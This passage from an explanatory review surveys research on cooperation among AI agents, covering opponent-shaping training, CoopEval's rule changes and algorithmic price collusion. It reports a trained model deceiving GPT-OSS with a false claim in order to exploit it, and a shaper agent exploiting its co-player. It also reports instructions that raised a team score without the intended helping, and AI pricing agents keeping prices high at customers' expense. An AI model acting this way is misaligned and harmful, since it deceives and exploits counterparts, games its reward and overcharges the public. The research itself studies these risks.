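A_t + βγ B_t (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …).

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting for more. B_t measures how well the current round turned out for the co-player. The number β sets the weight of the whole addition, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. The signs of the two factors determine what the addition does:

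| | Action is good for the co-player | Action is bad for the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has done well so far** | Makes it more likely | Makes it less likely |
| **Agent has done badly so far** | Makes it less likely | Makes it more likely |

Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the co-player. Ordinary training discourages cooperation because the agent's own advantage is negative. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, and training encourages cooperation. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −3.7, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training does.

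The formula follows from the assumption that the co-player tends to choose actions with higher expected returns. Suppose the co-player's move in round three helped the agent. If the agent returns the favour in round four, the co-player's earlier move yields a higher return, so the co-player has a reason to repeat it. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update also contains products of the two players' advantages. In their own experiments, small recurrent networks learned something close to tit-for-tat.

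They also prove that the added term has no effect once the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method presumably has to steer agents away from it before they reach it. A model that still cooperates sometimes is therefore a better starting point than one that always defects.

With more than two agents, the version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* multiplies the agent's past advantages by each co-player's current advantage. The past advantages are not separated by which co-player caused them, so an agent that has done badly learns to treat all its co-players worse, including those that cooperated.

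### Cooperation and resistance to exploitation

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 with Advantage Alignment eight times in each game. To keep the agents from adapting only to their latest selves, they played half the training games against stored earlier versions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a defector. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other games, with the payoff of the player named first on the left:

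| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

Against a defector, the new agents earned almost as much as they would have by always defecting. On average, they also seem to have taken advantage of cooperators, but two of the eight training runs in both Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm ended in greedy play. If those runs behaved like ordinary defectors, the other six earned about 43 against cooperators in Trust-and-Split, and the cooperators earned about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 for the agents and 114 for the cooperators. So successful training may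 have produced fair agents in Trust-and-Split and mildly exploitative ones in Split No-Comm.

As a harder test, the researchers froze a trained agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new Qwen model against it, to see whether the new model would find weaknesses. The new model learned to cooperate because it could not earn more any other way. When the researchers replaced the frozen agent with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the new model began to exploit GPT-OSS after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS accepted this. GPT-OSS was running with little reasoning and might have noticed the false claim at a higher setting.

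Removing the added term made every run greedy, even with the stored earlier versions of the model as co-players. Weis and colleagues found that varied co-players are enough for small sequence models to learn cooperation, but their agents met randomly drawn strategies of every kind. Earlier versions of one model are probably much more alike, which may explain the different result. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with language models.

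The method is also sensitive to its settings. Piche and colleagues chose a different β for each game, and report that if β is too large, agents can raise the added term by making their own advantages negative. When they used the Trust-and-Split settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. The method also requires access to the co-player's rewards during training, though not afterward. Someone who trains both players has these rewards, but a company whose agent deals with a competitor's agent usually does not.

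### Steering a co-player that is still learning

An agent that keeps learning can lose its good habits through further training, and a co-player may be able to direct the change. For example, the language-model shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues almost completely exploited another copy of the same model in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The same method worked in two other games. In Chicken, two ordinary learners settled into one swerving and the other driving straight, and either player could end up in either role. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving and forced its co-player to give way, so the shaper earned 2.98 and its co-player 1.01. This outcome is stable because the co-player would do even worse by driving straight too. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the shaper earned 0.99 and its co-player −0.99. Either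 player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random, so the shaper had made its co-player's moves predictable.

Starting out less cooperative did little to protect co-players from the shaper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned at least 3.95 against every co-player tested, whose initial probability of cooperating ranged from about 25% to 75%. It did have to keep cooperating for longer with the less cooperative ones.

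Shaping can also help the co-player, as it did when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs to favour mutual cooperation. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs is a less reliable way to make it benevolent. The shaper then does better by cooperating whatever the co-player does, so the co-player can defect without being punished.

### Penalties and incentives

Another approach is to add penalties to an agent's reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose the objective

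u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx,

where u is the agent's payoff, e is how much hostile opponents gain at its expense, c is how readily it joins in harmful coordination, and x is the harm to others or to overall welfare. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The researchers first trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 4B to imitate good strategies, and then applied reinforcement learning against fixed opponents in five games.

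The results vary by model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen's payoff rose from 1.64 to 2.38, and the measured gain of hostile opponents fell from 5.00 to 1.25. But the shortfall in joint welfare, which the objective also penalises, grew from 0.15 to 0.26. Gemma did not become harder to exploit in that game. In a simple form of poker, hostile opponents gained nothing against Qwen after 75 training steps, but by the end of training they gained more than they had at the start.

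It is unclear whether the penalties caused the improvements. Training compares each reward with the group average, so a penalty P that is the same in every game cancels out:

(u − P) − (average u − P) = u − average u.

Arumugam and colleagues recognise the problem and say they measure exploitability separately for each game. But their published algorithm calculates one penalty before the games begin and subtracts it from every reward, so the penalty would cancel out in each round. They also did not train a model on payoffs alone for comparison. Some or all of the gains could therefore come from ordinary practice against the fixed opponents.

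*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies help that lowers the helper's own reward and mainly benefits someone else. Each of two agents can answer its own question for a reward, or forgo that reward and accept a penalty to discover a danger in the other's task, which it can then post a warning about. If the agents pass on and use the warnings correctly, each earns 0.55 when both investigate and 0.35 when both work only for themselves. If only one investigates, it earns −0.10 and the other earns 0.50. This is a Stag Hunt with high fear, in which investigating is the better choice only if the other agent investigates more than 90% of the time.

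The training rewarded agents for choosing the actions the designer wanted, so it does not test what selfish learners would do. Even with this help, the results were uneven. Imitating successful examples raised the success rate of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) from 0.9% to 64.7%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 (0.6 billion), learned to investigate in about three quarters of cases but rarely passed on what it found, and its success rate stayed below 1%. Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) did not improve.

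Malenfant also optimised the instructions given to models without changing their weights. With instructions selected for a high score, the frontier model Muse Spark 1.1 raised its success rate from 22% to 100% but almost stopped investigating. The instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the dangerous one, and when Malenfant reversed this pattern, success fell to zero. A reward for the team's success can thus produce a high score without the help it was meant to encourage. A method called CREDIT avoids this by testing instructions on sets of four tasks that look identical but hide different dangers, and by rewarding an investigation only if it improves the outcome. With instructions selected by CREDIT, the same model investigated and succeeded every time, under either pattern.

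### The gap to current models

The experiments trained much smaller models than the leading ones in use at the end of 2026:

| Study | Models trained | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Own payoff |
| Piche and colleagues | Five models, 4 to 8 billion | Own payoff, the sum of payoffs, or own payoff with Advantage Alignment |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, about 4 billion | Own payoff minus penalties |
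| Malenfant | Open models, 0.6 to 32 billion | Matching the designer's chosen actions |

Malenfant tested frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but only changed their instructions. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest related training experiment, in which a model with 120 billion parameters was trained to work in teams of up to nine copies. The paper describes even this model as non-frontier. All the copies shared one reward, so they had no conflict of interest during training. In separate tests of collective action, cooperation did not rise steadily with training and depended on incentives and enforcement.

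Making a model larger does not remove the cause of defection, because an agent trained on its own payoff still ignores its co-player's losses. But a stronger model might start from a different strategy. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Ordinary training might preserve cooperation between two copies of such a model, because both would lose if either defected early. It might also destroy that cooperation, because training involves some random variation and one stray defection would end cooperation for the rest of that game. None of these studies tested which would happen.

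## CoopEval: which rules make language models cooperate

Training can make language models cooperate, but someone who runs a marketplace for other people's agents cannot retrain them and can only change the rules under which they interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such rule changes, with the same models playing the same games under each.

### Four games and one instruction

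CoopEval uses four social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3.
- The public goods game is a version of the pot game for three players, each with 1 point. The pot grows by half instead of doubling, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Undercutting by 1 always pays, until both name 2.
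- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares. But the partner earns more by keeping everything, and an investor who expects this does not invest, which leaves both with 4.

CoopEval tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times, and the whole benchmark produced over 50,000 decisions. CoopEval prompted each model to maximise its total points.

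When the models played each game once with no change to the rules, all of them except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

### Four changes to the rules

Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point. If the co-player then defects for the three rounds in which it can still see this, the defector loses 1 point in each, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 1.95 points.

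Under the reputation rule, players get a new partner every round and see that partner's record. Suppose A defects against B. A's next partner, C, has never met B but can see what A did and defect in return. One version of the rule shows only the partner's own recent games. The other also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners. C now has a defection on its record too, and later partners can tell that C was punishing A only if they can see A's record.

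A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can see. A good plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. A player's own payoffs are then:

| | Co-player delegates | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Player cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
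| **Player defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other two moves, and it is the best reply to a co-player that delegates. When only one player delegates, the plan has to defect on that player's behalf. If it cooperated instead, the other player could defect and earn 3.

A contract attaches a payment to each action, much like the reward transfers that Haupt and colleagues gave to trained agents. Suppose a player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. Two cooperators pay each other and still earn 2. A lone cooperator earns 0 + 2 = 2, and the defector earns 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

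The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes was used. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can sustain cooperation among purely selfish players. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, then each rule has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives the players that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also requires that players see the full history, including the records of earlier partners.

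The proofs all rely on the threat of returning to the old equilibrium. Under mediation, for example, every player proposes the plan above, votes only for it and delegates to it. A player who refuses to delegate can get at most the payoff from mutual defection.

With shorter histories, or with reputation that shows only the partner's own record, the proof establishes only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which players need not be willing to carry out their threats. This weaker result applies to repetition and reputation in the experiments because the models saw only three rounds.

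Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four rules, as it is in the ordinary repeated game, so the theorem does not determine whether the models will cooperate.

### How much of the gain the models achieved

To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that universal defection scores 0% and full cooperation 100%. The table applies the same scale to their published averages for each game:

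| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

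Contracts lead because of their results in the public goods game. Across the other three games, contracts averaged 78% and mediation 77%, and in the trust game repetition did better than either. With three players, a single player that refuses to delegate can ruin a mediator's plan, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often refused even when delegating was in their interest. Contracts were easier for them to use. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as keeping the point, whatever the other players did.

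Some results were more unequal than the averages suggest. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned an average of 1.78 points and Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. However, Claude's result varied widely and is based on only three runs of each combination.

The order of the top three rules is also uncertain because there were so few runs. Tewolde and colleagues tried repetition in the Prisoner's Dilemma with four other combinations of history length and continuation probability. Repetition scored 84% to 86%, as high as contracts did in the main experiment. Reputation never scored above 54% in the same tests, so it is much clearer that reputation does worse.

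The comparison also favours mediation and contracts because, as in the earlier contract experiments, enforcement is free. Repetition needs no enforcer.

### Why reputation did poorly

Under reputation, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before anyone had a record. Later, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they didn't reward a good record much, since they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

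Distrust can also spread. Suppose every player defects against anyone with a defection on record. After one defection, the defector's next partner punishes it and gets a bad record too. Those two can then cause two more players to get bad records, and so on. Seeing the records of earlier partners should prevent this, but the models did worse with the extra records, which the prompt showed as games nested inside other games.

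In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the version with only the partner's own record also did worse when another round was more likely, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. It achieved 54% of the gain when the chance of another round was 0.7, but only 32% when the chance was 0.9.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models lacked a shared norm for interpreting the records. A rating that counted only unprovoked defections would provide such a norm. CoopEval tested raw histories, so its result may not apply to rating systems in general.

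### What happens when successful models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns the most. Replicator dynamics, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, describes how a population changes under such pressure. In the version Tewolde and colleagues used, a model with population share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ against the current population has the next share

xᵢ exp(0.1 fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(0.1 fⱼ).

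Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2. Defectors keep this 1-point lead however the mix changes, so the cooperators' share falls to 47.5% after one step and below 1% after fifty. The average payoff meanwhile falls from 1.5 to about 1.

The same thing happened in CoopEval when the rules were left unchanged. The population began with equal numbers of each model but lost GPT-4o, the only one that often cooperated, and the share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%.

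Repetition reverses the selection pressure. With a continuation probability of 0.8, two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round and averages 0.8 per round, while the defector averages 1.4. In an equal mix of the two strategies, tit-for-tat averages (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4 and constant defection averages (1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.2, so tit-for-tat spreads. In CoopEval, selection raised the share of the gain to 99% under repetition and to about 100% under mediation and contracts. The method does not work for reputation, where partners change every round.

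These results depend on the starting population. In the example, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than a quarter of the population uses it at the start. Below that, defectors earn more and take over. CoopEval began with six models in equal shares, and most of them cooperated readily under the three rules. No new strategy could enter, so the test does not show whether a model trained to exploit the others would have spread.

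### The effect of telling models to maximise points

The models may have defected in the one-shot games because the prompt told them to maximise their points. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gave its models no goal. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double. The payoffs are those of CoopEval multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, compared with about half the time in CoopEval.

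But CoopEval also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, which can lower cooperation by itself. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out fifteen reasoning steps in a public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. They also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% (GPT-4o) | 16% (o1) |
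| Google | 96% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 3% (V3) | 0% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 100% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 96% (with extended thinking) |

Most of the reasoning models defected without being told to be selfish, so that instruction cannot fully explain defection. Reasoning cannot fully explain it either, since Claude mostly cooperated when it reasoned, and DeepSeek V3 defected without reasoning, as did the non-reasoning Gemini in CoopEval.

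*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) runs a cleaner test by changing only the goal in a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If they contribute fewer than 120 units in total, then with probability p they all lose whatever they have left. A player who contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, has 20 left. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, so reaching the target benefits the group only if p is above one half.

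With p at zero, contributing is a pure waste. The researchers gave five models a neutrally worded prompt, and then added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The average contributions, out of 40, were:

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
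| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Telling the models to pursue their own payoff nearly eliminated pointless contributions by Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's, so CoopEval probably finds less cooperation than it would with a prompt that states no goal. But the instruction did not always make the models calculate selfishly. Claude and Gemini still contributed an equal share at a risk of 10%, even though each player would have expected to keep 36 units if nobody had contributed. Extreme caution could explain that choice, but it could not explain why Grok contributed when there was no risk.

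Comparisons with people also show that cooperation depends on the model and the set-up. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated more than people in both conditions, and one Qwen model cooperated in every round. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) puts the usual human rate at 20% to 50%. Each model it tested either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated.

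An instruction to maximise points is still realistic, because an agent that bargains for a user should pursue that user's interests. The games are less realistic because they are small and well known, and hiding their names did not disguise them. In one published answer, Gemini 3 Flash works through the payoffs and identifies the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

### Newer models and a fifth rule

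Newer models still defect in one-shot games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 mini. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers then told each model how similar its co-player was to itself, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Suppose a player believes the co-player will make the same choice with probability b and otherwise defect. With CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half. Six of the nine models moved from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, and most of the change had occurred by the time similarity reached 60% to 80%.

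Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because a player's choice is evidence of what a similar player will do but does not cause it. GPT-5.4 mini treated the co-player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and less often above that.

Kundu and colleagues found that the source of a similarity score made little difference, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. This is a serious weakness in practice, because anyone who could inflate the score might get these models to cooperate with a defector.

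### Larger groups

CoopEval's games have two or three players, while Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. In half the prompts they asked for a strategy that served the group, and in the other half for a selfish one. The programs run without the model, so the researchers could run games with so many agents.

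The groups played three games for 20 rounds each. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. In a further simulation, 512 users copied the model and the attitude, collective or selfish, of users who earned more. The table shows the group's total payoff at the end, where 0% is the worst possible and 100% the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
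| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing enough to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

This public goods game doubles contributions, so a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 of it in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A player therefore loses more by contributing in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half the population cooperates, this happens in one of every 16 groups of four and practically never in groups of 64. Members of these all-cooperator groups earn a lot, and others copy them.

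These results limit what we can conclude from CoopEval's 99% for repetition under selection. Willis and colleagues also used repeated games, but their players could not single out a defector to punish.

Increasing the size of the population has a different effect from increasing the size of the groups. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and varied the size of the population they were drawn from. When the whole population was one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, because all six players face the same risk and a player who contributes less always expects to keep at least as much as the others. At a risk of 90%, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. With 30 agents playing in randomly mixed groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which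 almost always contributed exactly an equal share.

Even a group that mostly cooperates can fail because of one member. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, but five copies playing with one Qwen3-235B succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the others had not contributed enough extra to make up the difference.

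### Markets

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar rules in a simulated market. Eighteen self-interested agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

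Mediation worked best of the eight conditions, which included contracts, reputation and fines. In this market, the mediator could carry out an exchange itself, so both sides delivered. The researchers then added hostile agents and rewrote those agents' instructions several times to make them more damaging. The worst attack reduced the honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but trade continued. All the honest agents used the same model, so the experiment did not test whether weaker models would decline to delegate to the mediator, as they did in CoopEval.

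Contracts have also worked outside simple payoff tables. In a trading game where agents move around a board, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts produced more cooperation than ordinary trading, and that contracts written as formal programs worked best. They caution that such precise contracts may work less well in volatile settings, where the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

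## Pricing agents and cheating teams: cooperation at others' expense

CoopEval treats more cooperation as better, but that can be the wrong standard in a market, where two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of systems with many agents into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. In one experiment, language models trained on American or Indian driving rules had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations because one country's drivers yield to the right and the other's to the left. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.
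- **Conflict** occurs when agents have different goals and end up with an outcome that some could have improved on at no cost to the rest. The stripped orchards of Harvest are an example.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate although people do not want them to.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because in both cases agents have goals that lead to outcomes people don't want, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

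Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly for AI systems, as any unwanted cooperation. It is hard to say whether a pricing program intends to collude, and programs may coordinate without exchanging anything a court would recognise as a message.

A small example shows how the same act can be cooperation for one group and harm for another. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 4 to supply, and each can charge 8 or 10. A hundred customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A seller's profit is then:

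| | Other seller charges 10 | Other seller charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 10** | 300 | 0 |
| **Seller charges 8** | 400 | 200 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 10 is cooperation. If both sellers cooperate, together they earn 200 more than if both defect, and the customers pay 200 more. Competition law relies on the sellers defecting. But if they meet repeatedly, the threat of a price war can sustain the high price at any discount factor of one half or more.

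### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether independent learners would find such an arrangement on their own. Two Q-learning sellers set prices simultaneously in each period. Each chose from 15 prices and could base its choice on both sellers' prices from the previous period. The sellers started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

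Their products were similar but not identical, so the more expensive seller kept some of its customers. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and seller 1 sold the quantity

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. In the equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. If they set prices together to maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, they charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each.

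Calvano and colleagues measured where the sellers ended up between these two points. If π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit in the one-round equilibrium and π_M the monopoly profit, the profit gain is

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

A profit gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. Sellers who earned 0.320 each would have a profit gain of 0.097/0.114, or 0.85.

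The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs of each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

### A forced price cut

Economists generally reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, so high prices alone are not enough to show it. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple programs on Amazon that in 2011 reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million, which presumably helped neither seller.

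Calvano and colleagues tested directly whether the sellers punished price cuts. After the sellers had settled on their prices, the researchers made one of them cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. They then let both sellers follow their learned strategies again.

When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period, starting a short price war. Where both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Both sellers then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The extra sales from the forced cut did not make up for the price war, and the first seller's total discounted profit fell by 3% to 4%. Cutting the price was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

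The response to small price cuts especially suggests punishment. After a slight forced reduction, both sellers went below the reduced price before raising their prices again. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

The sellers never learned grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a single price cut forever. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to random exploration during training, which would sooner or later have made one seller cut its price by accident and left a pair using grim trigger stuck in a price war. Retaliation, which protected honest negotiators in Diplomacy, keeps prices high here.

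### Collusion or failed learning?

Perhaps the sellers charge high prices because they have not yet learned that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues take this possibility seriously because of a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak. In that study, Q-learning firms chose how much to produce, and they restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, although such firms cannot use threats. Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless Q-learners also cooperated, though they could not retaliate.

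Three checks count against this explanation for the pricing experiment:

1. **Sellers without memory** gained little. Their profit gain was only slightly higher than the restriction to 15 prices could produce by itself, which is up to about 12%.
2. **Less patient sellers** gained less. The profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35. It then rose a little as the discount factor fell further, which the theory of punishment does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning.
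3. **Few sellers had much to gain by changing strategy.** With one representative setting, both sellers were playing a best response to each other in about half of the runs. On average, a seller gave up only 0.2% of its payoff by not playing one.

Together with the forced price cut, these checks are strong evidence that the sellers had learned to collude. It is less clear how often this would happen elsewhere. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Learning was also slow, taking about 850,000 periods with a typical setting, or nearly 600 days for sellers who change their prices every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier.

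Prices also depend on the learning algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven other algorithms, including each with itself, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices. Two copies of UCB, which favours options it has seldom tried, stayed close to the highest price allowed. Bichler and colleagues also note that later studies found the Q-learning result sensitive to how the sellers explore and whether they use the same algorithm.

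Some evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across markets with any competition. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add that the same research found an increase only where all local competitors had adopted the software. That pattern fits collusion better than it fits software that simply predicts demand well. But margins do not show what strategies the programs used, and nobody could make a real station cut its price to see how its rival would respond.

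### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, since their training text already covers pricing and competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model sellers quickly reached high prices without instructions to collude, and that the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls the subject of that study "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning high prices from learning or AI-based programs that nobody designed to collude.

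Keppo and colleagues asked whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each saw its own price, sales and profit but had to work out how customers responded to prices. The researchers made sellers patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which the prompt told them to maximise profit. They found these prices, relative to the competitive level:

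| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on the market | 7% |
| A large and a small patient model | 21% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
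| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The threat of punishment explains most of these results. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to a future price war, so it has more reason to undercut. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices may not notice a price cut, and so cannot retaliate. The difference in size between models mattered little because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

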